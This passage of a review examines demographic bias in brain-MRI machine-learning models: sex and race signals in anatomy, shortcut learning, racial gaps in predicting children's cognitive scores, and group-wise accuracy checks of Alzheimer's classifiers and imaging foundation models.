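| OASIS-3 → OASIS-3 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| ADNI → ADNI | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| HCP → HCP | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| OASIS-3 → ADNI | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| OASIS-3 → HCP | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.50 |
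| ADNI → OASIS-3 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| ADNI → HCP | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| HCP → OASIS-3 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| HCP → ADNI | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.60 |

Within a dataset, anatomy alone predicted sex about as well as the original image did. Contrast predicted it less well, but usually better than chance. In a new dataset, predictions from contrast were often no better than chance, while those from anatomy generally stayed more accurate. For race, anatomy scored at least 0.82 in every comparison between datasets. Most of the information about sex and race in these scans therefore seems to come from brain structure.

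Predictions of sex from the original image were much less reliable in a new dataset. The drop to 0.60 from HCP to ADNI may partly reflect age, since HCP's participants were all under 37 and ADNI's were at least 55. In *Three-dimensional end-to-end deep learning for brain MRI analysis* (2025), a network predicted sex perfectly in UK Biobank (an AUC of 1.00), but less accurately in three other datasets (AUCs of 0.83 to 0.93).

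The separation of anatomy from contrast was incomplete. A simple model could still use the anatomy images to identify which of 15 combinations of scanner and settings had produced a scan, with 42.5 per cent accuracy compared with 6.7 per cent for guessing. The contrast numbers also predicted the volume inside the skull quite well. Much of this may not be leakage, because scanner settings alone predicted that volume almost as well, and different sites use different settings and recruit different people.

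The figures for race in ADNI are also unstable, because that sample had only 84 Black participants. A model trained on OASIS-3 classified race from ADNI's anatomy images better (0.99) than one trained on ADNI itself (0.82), probably because OASIS-3 provided twice as many Black participants for training.

These anatomical differences are not necessarily inborn, since illness and poverty can also affect the brain. But because of them, adjusting for scanner differences is unlikely to prevent a diagnostic network from detecting sex or race. Removing all the anatomical information associated with sex or race could also remove signs of disease.

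### Why a model may contain group information without using it

In a diagnostic neural network, the earlier layers turn a scan into a set of features, and the last layer weighs those features to produce a diagnosis. Researchers can check whether the features contain information about race by keeping the earlier layers fixed and training a new last layer to predict race. Gichoya and colleagues used this test on chest X-ray models. But as Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) point out in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, the new layer learns its own weights, so its success doesn't show that the original last layer used the information about race.

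An invented example with head size shows the difference. Men have larger heads than women on average, and larger heads tend to contain larger hippocampi. The table gives head size and hippocampus size in standard deviations from the overall average.

| Person | Head size | Hippocampus | Hippocampus minus head size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy man | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Healthy woman | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Man with Alzheimer's | +1 | −1 | −2 |
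| Woman with Alzheimer's | −1 | −3 | −2 |

Information about a group can make a diagnosis fairer. A network that diagnoses people from the last column treats men and women alike, but it has to measure head size, which a new last layer could use to identify everyone's sex. If researchers removed head size to hide sex from the network, only the hippocampus column would remain, and the network could no longer distinguish the healthy woman from the man with Alzheimer's, who both have a value of −1.

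According to Glocker and colleagues, the danger arises when disease status and group membership are correlated, so that a model that learns to predict one also partly predicts the other. This can happen when most patients in a training set come from one group and most healthy people come from another.

### Linking the diagnosis to sex or race

Achara and colleagues created this situation on purpose. In their experiment, a group's share of the patients differed from its share of the healthy people, and they reversed the difference in the test set. A group that is only scarce, by contrast, may have the same proportion of patients as everyone else. The first three rows of the table below are invented examples, and the last uses the ADNI sample of Petersen and colleagues. The final column shows how often a model would be right if it classified people by sex alone, with every man labelled as having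 Alzheimer's and every woman as not having it, and the two diagnoses weighted equally.

| Dataset | Alzheimer's: men, women | Healthy: men, women | Correct answers from sex alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women scarce, no link to diagnosis | 90, 10 | 90, 10 | 50% |
| Equal numbers of men and women, strong link | 80, 20 | 20, 80 | 80% |
| Test set with the link reversed | 20, 80 | 80, 20 | 20% |
| ADNI (Petersen and colleagues) | 181, 154 | 282, 366 | 55% |

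When women are scarce in the training data but as likely as men to have Alzheimer's, sex does not help predict the diagnosis, so training does not teach a network to use it. When sex and diagnosis are strongly linked, a network can use sex as a shortcut, which works well in training but fails badly once the link is reversed. Testing networks with a strong link that is then reversed can show whether they are able to take the shortcut, but it exaggerates the harm to expect from an ordinary dataset. In ADNI, the link is so weak that predicting the diagnosis from sex alone is barely better than guessing.

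Achara and colleagues compared networks trained on linked data with networks trained on data in which each group's share was about the same in training and testing. Both versions had the same share of people with Alzheimer's disease. In two experiments that linked the diagnosis to sex, F1 scores fell more for people with Alzheimer's disease than for healthy people. Accuracy generally rose for the combinations of sex and diagnosis that were common in training and fell for those that were rare.

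A shortcut would produce this pattern, but the cause could be simpler. If most of the patients in a training set are men, the network has few examples of Alzheimer's disease in women and may not learn what it looks like in them. To look for more direct evidence of a shortcut, the team ranked brain regions by their importance to each network. They then checked whether the regions that gained importance after training on linked data also mattered for predicting sex. The correlations were between 0.59 and 0.85.

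Some correlation was inevitable, because the team measured both sets of changes against the same baseline network. In a test that allowed for this, the result was significant for both types of network in one sex experiment and for neither in the other. The study therefore provides reasonable but not conclusive evidence that networks can use sex as a shortcut.

The evidence for race is weaker. Performance fell by less than in the sex experiments, but this does not show that networks are less likely to use race than sex, because the test was milder. There were too few Black participants to link race to diagnosis as strongly, or to run a second version of the experiment. The correlations between brain regions were only 0.32 for one type of network and 0.08 for the other. Achara and colleagues acknowledge that one of the networks may also have done badly for Black people with Alzheimer's disease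 simply because it had so few to learn from.

### Simulated brains with a known shortcut

In real scans, researchers never know every difference between two groups. Stanley, Souza and colleagues (2023), in *Towards objective and systematic evaluation of bias in artificial intelligence*, avoided this problem by simulating 2,002 brains. They gave each brain a different overall shape by stretching or compressing a template in ways derived from real scans. They gave half of the brains a "disease" by altering the left insular cortex. They also altered a second region in some brains to mark them as members of an invented group, which included 70 per cent of the brains with the disease but only 30 per cent of the others.

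The same simulated people also appeared in a version without the second change, which served as a comparison. In that version, the network had almost the same sensitivity and false alarm rate in both groups. With the group's mark in a region next to the disease, the results were very different:

| | Group with the mark | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 93.9% | 73.5% |
| False alarms among healthy people | 26.8% | 7.8% |
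| Accuracy | 88.2% | 87.2% |

The network had evidently learned to treat the mark as a sign of disease. It missed more patients without the mark and wrongly flagged more healthy people with it. Yet accuracy was almost the same in both groups, and overall accuracy rose from 84.8 to 87.7 per cent because the test set contained the same link between group and disease. A team that checked only accuracy would have concluded that the network had improved and was fair. When the mark was on the other side of the brain, the gaps were smaller but still substantial.

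These brains are far simpler than real ones, and Stanley and colleagues did not design the invented group to resemble any real population, so the sizes of the gaps cannot be used to predict what would happen with sex or race. But because they knew exactly where the shortcut was, they could test whether hiding it from the network would solve the problem.

Stanley and colleagues retrained the network until a new last layer, using the network's features, could do no better than chance at telling which brains had the mark. When the mark was next to the disease, this reduced the gap in sensitivity caused by the mark from 22 to 12 percentage points, and the gap in false alarms from 20 to 16. They suggest that the mark and the disease looked too similar for the network to separate them fully. Reweighting, which did not try to hide the group, almost eliminated both gaps. On brains without any mark,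 trying to hide the group reduced average accuracy from 84.8 to 79.3 per cent.

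## Experiments on race and the prediction of cognitive scores

Few Alzheimer's datasets contain enough Black patients for researchers to retrain a model on different racial mixes. The ABCD study has usable scans from hundreds of Black children, so researchers have used it for larger experiments. The models in these experiments predict a child's score on a behaviour questionnaire or a cognitive test, such as one of vocabulary or memory, and do not diagnose disease. The children come from the general population, not from clinics.

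The predictions are also much weaker than those of a good dementia model. In the best-known of these studies, a measure counted as predictable if the correlation between predicted and actual scores was above 0.15. At 0.15, the predictions account for about 2 per cent of the variation in scores.

### Testing on matched pairs

That study, by Li and colleagues, used resting functional MRI from 948 young adults in HCP and 5,351 children in ABCD. The team divided each brain into 419 regions and calculated the functional connectivity between every pair, which gives 87,571 values per person. Their main method, kernel ridge regression, predicts a person's score roughly as a weighted average of the scores in the training set. People whose connectivity is most like that person's get the most weight, so the prediction for someone who resembles few people in the training set is based on poor matches.

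Li and colleagues trained their main models on participants of all races, most of them White. ABCD supplied 2,999 White and 635 Black children, and HCP 721 White and 129 Black adults. For testing, they paired Black participants with White participants of the same sex and similar age who had moved about as much in the scanner and had similar actual scores. In ABCD, both children in a pair also came from the same site and had similar head sizes and similarly educated parents. Pairing people by score matters because these models pull predictions towards the average, so they make larger errors for people with extreme scores. Without this pairing, a model could appear less accurate for one group only because that group had more extreme scores.

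In HCP, prediction errors were significantly smaller for White participants on 42 of 51 measures and for Black participants on none. In ABCD, they were smaller for White children on 20 of 36 measures and for Black children on five. Many of these comparisons involve scores that the model could hardly predict for anybody. Of the six predictable measures in HCP, errors were smaller for White participants on five. Of the roughly ten in ABCD, errors were smaller for White children on four, including vocabulary and working memory, and for Black children on one, a test of visual puzzles called matrix reasoning.

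When the team switched to a simpler linear method, most of the significant differences still favoured White participants, but the result for matrix reasoning changed to favour them as well. The overall pattern is therefore more reliable than the result for any single test.

In ABCD, the model also underestimated cognitive scores more often for Black children than for their White matches. For rule-breaking, aggression and social problems, it tended to overestimate Black children's scores by more than White children's.

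### Training on Black children, White children or both

Li and colleagues then retrained the ABCD models on Black children only, on an equal number of White children from the same sites, and on an equal mix of the two. HCP had too few Black participants for this. The Black-only training sets contained about 400 children, according to The Transmitter's *Biases skew behavioral predictions from brain scans*. The table shows how many of the 36 measures had significantly smaller errors for one group.

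| Training set | Smaller errors for White children | Smaller errors for Black children | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| White children only | 25 | 1 | 10 |
| Equal numbers of both | 22 | 5 | 9 |
| Black children only | 18 | 8 | 10 |

Training on Black children improved predictions for other Black children on several tests, including vocabulary, working memory and delayed recall. It also worked better on these tests than training on the mixture, even though the mixture seems to have combined the other two training sets and so would have been twice as large. Black children's scans were evidently more useful than White children's for predicting these scores in other Black children.

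Yet for half of the measures, predictions were still more accurate for White children when the training set contained no White children. A shortage of Black children in the training data cannot explain those gaps.

The counts in the table do not show how large the gaps were, or whether they closed because one group's predictions improved or the other's got worse. For overall cognition, White-only training produced a significant gap and Black-only training did not. The reverse was true for fluid cognition, which covers reasoning and other skills that depend less on learned knowledge. In that case, Black-only training left White children with smaller errors, even though predictions for Black children had improved, probably because predictions for White children had improved as well.

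The White-only and Black-only models learned broadly similar links between connectivity and scores, with some clear differences. For two recall tests, stronger connections between certain visual and limbic areas went with higher scores in the White-only model and lower scores in the Black-only model. This is like the earlier two-slope example, but with slopes of opposite sign. Some of the differences may be due to chance, since even two models trained on different random samples of 400 White children would not match exactly.

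### Gaps in different kinds of scan

*When Brain Models Aren’t Universal* compared 81 MRI measures as predictors of cognitive functioning in ABCD. The researchers trained models on White children, on Black children, on children sampled without regard to ethnicity, and on equal numbers of White and Black children.

Models trained on one group performed best within that group. Sampling without regard to ethnicity, which is common practice, favoured White children. Training on equal numbers from each group narrowed the gaps without reducing accuracy, so this study found no sign of the loss of accuracy for the larger group that appeared in the example with two slopes. Adding Black children to the training data improved predictions for them until the two groups were equal in size, after which the gains diminished.

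Structural MRI had the largest gaps, and functional MRI recorded during a task had smaller ones. Measures more strongly related to cognition also tended to work more equally for both groups. Combining several kinds of scan into one model made the predictions more accurate but not fairer.

The difference between structural and functional scans may partly reflect who was in each sample. *Supervised Domain Adaptation Mitigates Cross-Ethnicity Prediction Error in Neuroimaging-Based Cognitive Prediction*, a later study of the same cohort, also found its largest gaps in structural measures. A reviewer of that study points out that its samples ranged from about 4,000 to more than 11,000 children depending on the type of scan. Peverill and colleagues found that quality checks for functional MRI exclude Black children and children from poorer homes more often. A structural analysis may therefore include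 many disadvantaged children whom a functional analysis leaves out. To test this, researchers would have to compare the two kinds of scan in the same children.

### A wider spread of scores

A group can have larger prediction errors because its members' scores vary more. In *Racialized Heteroscedasticity in Neuroimaging Features, Behavior Measures, and Neuroimaging-Based Predictive Models*, Fields, Rosenblatt and colleagues (2026) looked for unequal variance (heteroscedasticity) between groups in ABCD. Variance differed significantly between Black and White children on 30 of 36 behavioural measures, and was larger among Black children on 27 of those 30. The team suggests that stress, hardship and access to support vary more within the Black group.

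They then predicted the scores from resting connectivity in 3,892 White and 844 Black children. Twenty measures were at least modestly predictable. Squared errors were larger for Black children on 18 of the 20, but the correlation between predicted and actual scores was also higher for them on 15.

Fields and colleagues used a simulation to show how this can happen even when brain and behaviour are related in the same way in both groups. They generated a score that rose by 0.5 points for every point on a brain measure, with random noise added, and fitted one line to both groups. They then varied the spread of the brain measure and the score in the second group. The table gives the expected results for four of their settings.

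| Group | Variance of brain measure | Variance of score | Average squared error | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 1 | 3 | 2.75 | 0.29 |
| Second group, scores vary more | 1 | 6 | 5.75 | 0.20 |
| Second group, both vary more | 2 | 4.5 | 4.00 | 0.33 |
| Second group, both doubled | 2 | 6 | 5.50 | 0.29 |

The third row has the pattern found in ABCD, with a larger error and a higher correlation. The fitted line is correct for everyone, so neither balanced sampling nor a separate model for each group would remove the difference in error, though better predictors might. The larger error still matters to people in the second group, because predictions for them are likely to be further from the truth.

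Fields and colleagues also found that the predictions varied more among Black children for 16 of the 20 measures. Only two of these differences were individually significant after correction for multiple tests. The overall pattern was significant, but the test treated the 20 measures as independent, although they came from the same children. In the brain data, about 16 per cent of the 35,778 resting connections differed significantly in variance before any correction. Only two did after the team balanced the groups and corrected for site, income, head motion and multiple tests.

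Unequal variance is a less convincing explanation for the gaps Li and colleagues found in ABCD. After they paired children with similar scores, the variances no longer differed significantly between Black and White children. In HCP, where there were fewer people to choose from, the variances still differed for 13 measures, so unequal variance may explain part of the gap there.

### Neighbourhood as a shortcut

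Living conditions can affect both a child's brain and their test scores. *Patterns of brain-wide associations reflect socioeconomics* (Marek, 2026) compared how strongly 649 characteristics of ABCD children were related to their brain scans. Of the 40 characteristics with the strongest links to resting connectivity, 37 concerned the child's socioeconomic circumstances. The strongest link was with an index of the social and economic opportunities in the child's neighbourhood.

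Marek's team then trained models to predict IQ, by which they meant the total score on a battery of cognitive tests. They used training sets of 579 children with the same distribution of IQ but different backgrounds, and tested each model on children from all backgrounds:

- With training children from the full range of neighbourhoods, predicted and actual scores had a correlation of 0.30.
- With children from disadvantaged neighbourhoods only, the correlation was also 0.30.
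- With children from advantaged neighbourhoods only, it was 0.01.

The narrow range of backgrounds alone cannot explain the last result, because training only on disadvantaged children worked as well as training on everyone. The advantaged sample also differed in that neighbourhood and IQ were almost unrelated within it. Models trained on more mixed samples to predict IQ predicted neighbourhood opportunity better than they predicted IQ. Marek's team concludes that the models had learned to detect a child's circumstances, which correlate with test scores. This is shortcut learning, with neighbourhood as the shortcut, as sex was in the Alzheimer's experiments.

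After the team adjusted scores for neighbourhood, the correlation between predicted and actual IQ fell from 0.36 to 0.23, so some of the link between brain and IQ remained. Mesa (2026), in *IQ’s link to brain structure, function in children may be a mirage*, reports that the researchers caution that the study cannot prove that living conditions cause the brain differences. The psychologist Russ Poldrack, who was not involved, told Mesa that some of what the scans picked up may be a temporary state. The strongest links were in sensory and motor areas, whose connectivity also changes with tiredness and caffeine.

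Marek's team did not compare errors between Black and White children, so the study offers only indirect evidence about the racial gap. But a model that relies on signs of a child's neighbourhood could make errors in the direction that Li and colleagues found. Suppose children in advantaged neighbourhoods average 105 on a test, children in disadvantaged ones average 95, and a model detects only the type of neighbourhood. A White child and a Black child both score 100, and their parents have the same education. The White child lives in an advantaged neighbourhood, but the Black child lives in a disadvantaged one, as Black children in ABCD more often do. The model predicts 105 for the White child and 95 for the Black child.

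In this example, the model underestimates the Black child's score, but the two errors are the same size. If both children had scored 103, the error would be 2 points for the White child and 8 for the Black child. If both had scored 97, it would be 8 points for the White child and 2 for the Black child. The shortcut therefore explains the direction of the errors more easily than it explains why they were generally larger for Black children.

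### Templates, image quality and the tests themselves

Other explanations concern the measurements. Sarah Genon, who led the study by Li and colleagues, told The Transmitter that the methods for preparing scans had been optimised for mostly White populations. These methods include the standard templates and the map that Li and colleagues used to divide the cortex into regions. They cited evidence that Chinese templates improve segmentation in Chinese participants, but knew of no equivalent for people of African descent, so nobody had measured how much a better template would help Black participants.

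The reviewers of the *Supervised Domain Adaptation* study disagree about the likely cause. One finds the results consistent with poorer data quality. The measures with the largest gaps included the volumes of deep brain structures, which are often noisy. Much of the improvement from adapting the models came from those structures and from the front and back tips of the brain, which software is likely to distort most when it fits a scan to a template. Another reviewer objects that the study treats racial differences as a sampling problem and largely ignores the unequal environments in which the children grew up. This reviewer also questions the assumption that Black children's brains should predict scores the same way White children's do, since stress during development might change which brain features predict scores.

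A third reviewer says models might use the scanning site as a proxy for race, because Black children are unevenly spread across ABCD's sites and scanners. Li and colleagues reduced this risk by pairing children within sites. As a stricter check, the reviewer suggests testing each model only at sites that supplied none of its training data.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How does machine learning bias in prediction of behavioral phenotypes*, support the view that there are several causes. They compared errors in predicting more than 100 behavioural measures with eight characteristics of participants and their scans, in two cohorts of young people and one of young adults. Head motion, head size and shape, and sex or gender were consistently linked to errors on multiple measures. These links are correlations, and head motion varies with age and family background, so the results do not separate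 technical causes from social ones.

The test scores may also be inaccurate. Researchers validated most of the tests in White populations, and a score can reflect schooling, practice with tests and stress during them as well as the ability the test is supposed to measure. If a test underestimates some Black children's working memory, their scores distort the measured gap just as mistaken diagnoses do.

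Poor templates and unreliable tests could explain a gap even when every child in the training set is Black, because they degrade the data before training starts.

### What matching on income can settle

Li and colleagues lacked the data to compare Black and White families with the same income well, which seems an obvious way to separate these explanations. Income was missing for 93 of the 635 Black children in ABCD, so they matched on parental education instead. In HCP, matching on education or income would have left too few Black participants, so they statistically adjusted the scores and connectivity to remove the part related to either.

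If a racial gap disappeared among families with equal incomes, income or something correlated with it would be a likely cause. If the gap remained, living conditions could still explain it, because families with the same income can differ in savings, schools, neighbourhood and experience of discrimination. Marek's team found that restricting the training set by neighbourhood weakened the IQ models more than restricting it by family income or parental education. Neighbourhood therefore seems to carry information that the two family measures miss.

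Matching the children in the test set also leaves the training set unchanged. When Li and colleagues compared White-only with Black-only training, they chose the White children at random within each site, without matching their circumstances to those of the Black children. The two training sets therefore probably differed in wealth and neighbourhood as well as race. Black-only training may have helped Black children partly because the children in the training set lived in conditions more like their own. Training a third model on White children from poorer neighbourhoods would help to separate the effect of race from that of living conditions.

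Matching also has the drawback of excluding many participants. Li and colleagues found matches for between 192 and 301 of the 635 Black children, depending on the measure. In HCP, they set aside 28 hard-to-match Black participants, who tended to be poorer and less educated than the rest. The model may work worst for the people left out, in which case the gap in ordinary use would be larger than the measured one.

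### Relevance to diagnosis

The sizes of these gaps cannot be applied to dementia. Alzheimer's disease causes brain shrinkage that is visible on scans of older people, whereas connectivity is only weakly linked to test scores in healthy children. In *When Brain Models Aren't Universal*, measures more strongly linked to the outcome worked more equally across groups. If that holds for dementia, gaps might be smaller there. This is a guess from one cohort of children, and the dementia models of Ho and colleagues still missed more Black and Hispanic patients than White patients after balanced training.

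The benefit of training on a group's own scans has more support, because Ho and colleagues found a similar pattern in dementia. The doubts about test validity also apply to diagnosis, since clinicians use memory and thinking tests to decide who has mild cognitive impairment or dementia.

Scores are more directly linked to diagnosis for psychiatric conditions, because high scores for aggression or rule-breaking can contribute to a diagnosis. Li and colleagues warn that a system relying on predictions like theirs could wrongly label more Black children as having a disorder.

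## Checks of trained disease classifiers, group by group

Most teams that build a diagnostic model train it on the cohort they have, without experimenting with the mix of people in it. Some then compare the model's accuracy across groups. This comparison can show whether the model is less accurate for a group, but not whether the group's scarcity in the training data is the reason.

### Three diseases and three kinds of model

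The most optimistic results come from a study of Alzheimer's disease, schizophrenia and autism that Wang and colleagues published in *PNAS* in January 2023. Its groups were very unequal in size. In the Alzheimer's data, from the iSTAGING consortium, 70.6 per cent of participants were European American, 8.8 per cent African American and 1.5 per cent Asian American. Women made up 37.4 per cent of the schizophrenia data and only 13 per cent of the autism data, which came from ABIDE.

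Wang and colleagues first trained a small neural network, their baseline, on measurements from T1 scans with little preparation. They then retrained it, this time filling in missing values, correcting skewed measurements and searching systematically for the best training settings. They used the same methods to build an ensemble, which combines the predictions of many different models. A last version of the ensemble also received demographic, clinical and genetic information and cognitive test scores. The table gives the AUC for all participants together.

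| Disease | Baseline network | Retrained network | Ensemble, scans only | Ensemble, all data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.924 | 0.924 | 0.935 | 0.968 |
| Schizophrenia | 0.806 | 0.762 | 0.811 | 0.866 |
| Autism | 0.572 | 0.565 | 0.631 | 0.663 |

The baseline network's AUC was higher for women in Alzheimer's disease and for men in schizophrenia. It also did worse for people over 35 in the schizophrenia data and for people under 20 in the autism data. After careful retraining, the only statistically significant gap was between the studies that supplied the schizophrenia data. The ensembles had no significant gaps by sex, age, race or study. Wang and colleagues conclude that a properly trained model need not be biased, even when its training data are badly unbalanced.

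A direct comparison between the models supports part of this claim. The ensembles had significantly smaller demographic parity and equalised odds differences than the baseline network for every characteristic, so careful training reduced the gaps and did not just make them too uncertain to detect.

The baseline network's AUC, however, did not differ significantly between racial groups in Alzheimer's disease or schizophrenia, and the team did not compare racial groups in autism. The study is therefore weak evidence that careful training can correct a racial gap in AUC.

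Retraining also lowered the network's overall AUC in schizophrenia, from 0.806 to 0.762. The gap between men and women may have closed partly because predictions for men got worse. The ensemble avoided this drop, but its highest scores, in the last column, should be read with caution for a different reason. Clinicians use cognitive tests to diagnose Alzheimer's disease, so a model that receives those test scores already has some of the information used to make the diagnosis.

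### What five test sets can detect

Wang and colleagues calculated each group's AUC in five test sets and compared the averages. Each sex therefore had only five AUC values, however many people were tested. With five values per group, a gap between two groups is significant at the study's threshold of 0.01 only if it is more than about 2.1 times the standard deviation of the AUC between test sets. The AUC varies most in small groups, so this method is least likely to find gaps that affect the most under-represented groups.

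Suppose an autism test set contains 174 males and 26 females, and half of each sex have autism. At an AUC of about 0.63, the females' AUC would have a standard deviation of about 0.11 from chance alone, compared with 0.04 for the males. The gap between the sexes would have to reach about 0.18 to be statistically significant. A model with an AUC of 0.65 for males and 0.50 for females, which is no better than guessing, would usually pass as unbiased.

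The result for sex in Alzheimer's disease is an example of this uncertainty. After retraining, the gap between men and women was not statistically significant (p = 0.086), but its effect size, measured by Cohen's f, was 0.69. Cohen's f compares the differences between groups with the variation within them, and researchers usually call values above 0.40 large.

With two groups, an f of 0.69 means the averages are about 1.4 standard deviations apart. If each sex's AUC had a standard deviation of 0.02 between test sets, the gap would be about 0.03, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from just below zero to almost 0.06. The usual label of "large" is misleading with only five values per sex, because chance would produce an f above 0.40 almost three times in ten even if there were no real gap. The result is compatible with both equal accuracy and a substantial gap.

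It is also unclear how much the gap shrank. Seven of the study's eight p-values for sex match the reported effect sizes almost exactly. The exception is the baseline network for Alzheimer's disease, where an f of 1.13 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.013, not the reported 0.002. One of the two figures may be a misprint. If the correct p-value is 0.013, the baseline network's gap was not significant at the 0.01 threshold either.

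Holm and colleagues wrote a letter to the journal to qualify the findings. Wang, Chaudhari and Davatzikos responded in *Reply to Holm et al* (2023) that the original paper had already been clear on their points, and repeated that well-known safeguards can significantly reduce bias. The evidence supports this claim better than the stronger claim that the models are equally accurate for everyone.

### When the test group differs from the training group

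A model can be about equally accurate for every group in one cohort and still fail in a cohort with a different mix of people. Benkarim, Paquola and colleagues (2022) studied this problem in autism and other developmental conditions in *Population heterogeneity in clinical cohorts affects the predictive accuracy of brain imaging*. They used data from 297 ABIDE participants at four sites and 551 young people in the Healthy Brain Network, which recruits in and around New York.

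Benkarim and colleagues combined each person's age, sex and scanning site into a propensity score, which is the estimated probability that the person has the diagnosis, calculated without using the scan. For example, the Healthy Brain Network sample included 84 males and 22 females with autism, and 50 males and 52 females with no diagnosis. Based on sex alone, a male's score would be 84 out of 134, or 63 per cent, and a female's 22 out of 74, or 30 per cent. Adding age and site makes the score more specific.

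The team then grouped people by their scores and varied which people they used to train and test a simple classifier. The classifier used either cortical thickness in 100 regions or the functional connectivity between those regions. Its accuracy depended substantially on how diverse the participants were, even after the team matched patients with healthy people and adjusted for age, sex and site. The brain patterns it relied on also changed, most of all in the default mode network, a set of regions active at rest.

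These results are compatible with those of Wang and colleagues, who tested their models on people from the same cohorts as the training data. But they suggest that reassuring results in one cohort may not hold at a hospital whose patients differ from that cohort in several ways at once.

"Diversity" has a narrow meaning here, since the propensity score did not include race. Only five of the 297 ABIDE participants were female, so the ABIDE part of the study is about age and site. The Healthy Brain Network has many more girls, but they are unevenly divided between the diagnoses. Based on the figures above, a rule that labelled every male as autistic and every female as healthy would have an AUC of 0.65, slightly higher than the 0.63 of Wang and colleagues' ensemble on ABIDE scans. A network could therefore appear to detect autism in such a sample by using sex.

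### Foundation models tested on ADNI

More recent checks cover foundation models, which are large models that researchers pretrain on many scans and then adapt to particular tasks. Dsouza, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A4-MR*, describe one that GE HealthCare pretrained on about 50,000 MRI examinations of 16 parts of the body. To test it on Alzheimer's disease, they left the model unchanged and trained a small classifier on its output. They used scans from 1,731 ADNI participants, of whom 339 had Alzheimer's disease, 871 had MCI and 521 were cognitively normal.

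The most accurate version concentrated on the hippocampus and nearby structures. It distinguished people with Alzheimer's disease from cognitively normal people with an AUC of 0.870 for women and 0.892 for men. The AUC was 0.889 for people under 70, 0.888 for people in their seventies and 0.899 for people 80 or over. None of these differences was significant.

Unlike Wang and colleagues, Dsouza and colleagues estimated uncertainty by repeatedly drawing random samples of patients, which accounts for the size of each group. If men and women were equally common in each diagnostic category, the gap of 2.2 points (hundredths of AUC) between the sexes would have a margin of error of roughly 5 points either way. That rules out a very large gap but not a moderate one. The gap also favors men, whereas Klingenberg and colleagues found that networks did better for women in ADNI.

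Two competing models did have significant gaps:

- BrainIAC, a foundation model for brain MRI, had an AUC 8.3 points higher for men than for women when distinguishing MCI from normal cognition.
- MRI-CORE, which its developers pretrained on scans of many body parts, had a gap of 10.5 points between age groups when detecting Alzheimer's disease.

The comparison involved at least four models, three tasks (the third was estimating age) and three characteristics (sex, age group and scanner strength), which makes at least 36 tests. One or two of these would be significant by chance at the usual threshold. BrainIAC's gap was also on MCI, a task that no model did well. Even the best version of A4-MR had an overall AUC of only 0.636. The company that built the model with the best results also produced the comparison, so an independent team should repeat it.

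The team also trained the small classifier on one sex at a time. For women, the AUC was 0.828 after training on women and 0.848 after training on men. For men, it was 0.853 after training on women and 0.859 after training on men. Neither difference was significant, and training on everyone worked better than either. This agrees with the earlier ADNI experiments, in which a shortage of women did not make models less accurate for women. Another model, MedImageInsight, was 9.2 points worse for women after training only on women than after training only on men.

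Dsouza and colleagues compared racial groups only in prostate scans, not in ADNI. They found no detectable difference in that comparison, which included 43 Black patients.

### Equal AUCs with unequal errors

Even when a model has the same AUC in two groups, a shared threshold can produce very different error rates. This happened with age in A4-MR, which missed 43% of people with Alzheimer's disease who were under 70 but 17% of those aged 70 or over. It wrongly flagged none of the cognitively normal people under 70 and 17% of the older ones.

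Every model that the team tested on ADNI flagged older people more often, probably because ordinary ageing shrinks the brain, which raises their scores whether or not they are ill. Checking only AUC would have missed this. Choosing a separate threshold for each age group could reduce the problem without retraining the model.

Scanners had a similar effect. A4-MR's sensitivity was 14.9 points lower on 3-tesla scans than on 1.5-tesla scans, and its false alarm rate was 10.5 points lower. The other models' sensitivity fell by 15 to 22 points and their false alarm rates by 19 to 26. Scanner strength may not be the only cause, because ADNI used the two types in different phases and processed the images differently. This kind of shift could look like a difference between groups of patients if a hospital that serves mainly one group has a different scanner from the hospitals in the training data.

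A4-MR's errors did not shift in this way between men and women, but BrainIAC's sensitivity was 29.5 points higher for men. The racial gaps reported for Alzheimer's models also tend to be in sensitivity. *Dual-Model Deep Learning for Alzheimer's Prognostication* (Moayedikia, Fin and Wiil, 2025), whose own model uses spinal fluid and not scans, cites an evaluation by Yuan and colleagues in which sensitivity was up to 25 per cent lower for Hispanic than for non-Hispanic participants and differed by up to 28 per cent between Black and White participants. These are the largest gaps among several algorithms, so a typical gap would be smaller. Even so, they show why similar AUCs across racial groups, which Wang and colleagues found, do not rule out unequal rates of missed diagnosis.

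### A model pretrained on hospital patients

Research volunteers differ from patients, so a model trained on ordinary hospital scans might avoid some of the imbalance in research cohorts. *Learning Sparse Latent Predictive Foundation Model for Multimodal Neuroimaging* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Neuro-JEPA, a model pretrained on 1.55 million scans from 282,693 patients of NYU Langone, a hospital system in New York. During pretraining, the model predicted features of hidden parts of a scan from the visible parts, which does not require diagnoses.

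Demographic records were available for 155,064 of the patients. About 52 per cent were White, 9 per cent Black and 4 per cent Asian or Pacific Islander. The remaining third had another, unknown or withheld race or ethnicity. Black patients made up 14 per cent of the three named groups combined. The 14,486 Black patients far outnumber those in any research cohort described so far, though most did not have dementia. Hispanic patients had no category of their own, so their number is unknown.

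Huang and colleagues tested the model on four conditions (brain cancer, hydrocephalus, swelling of the brain and dementia) in NYU Langone patients whose scans were kept out of pretraining. For each condition, they compared AUCs by age, sex, race and scanner manufacturer, and measured the gap between the highest and lowest groups. Performance was broadly similar across groups, with few large gaps. The main ones were between scanner manufacturers, for two types of scan other than T1. Most of the pretraining scans came from Siemens machines.

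Huang and colleagues attribute these gaps to realistic differences in the data rather than a systematic failure of the model. That is plausible, but the gaps affect patients scanned on another manufacturer's machine whatever the cause. Dsouza and colleagues found a similar problem in prostate scans, where every model had an AUC 9 to 10 points lower on GE machines than on Siemens machines. The gap for one model, A4-MR, fell to 1.8 points when it processed only the area around the prostate. Nobody has yet shown that this approach works for brain scans.

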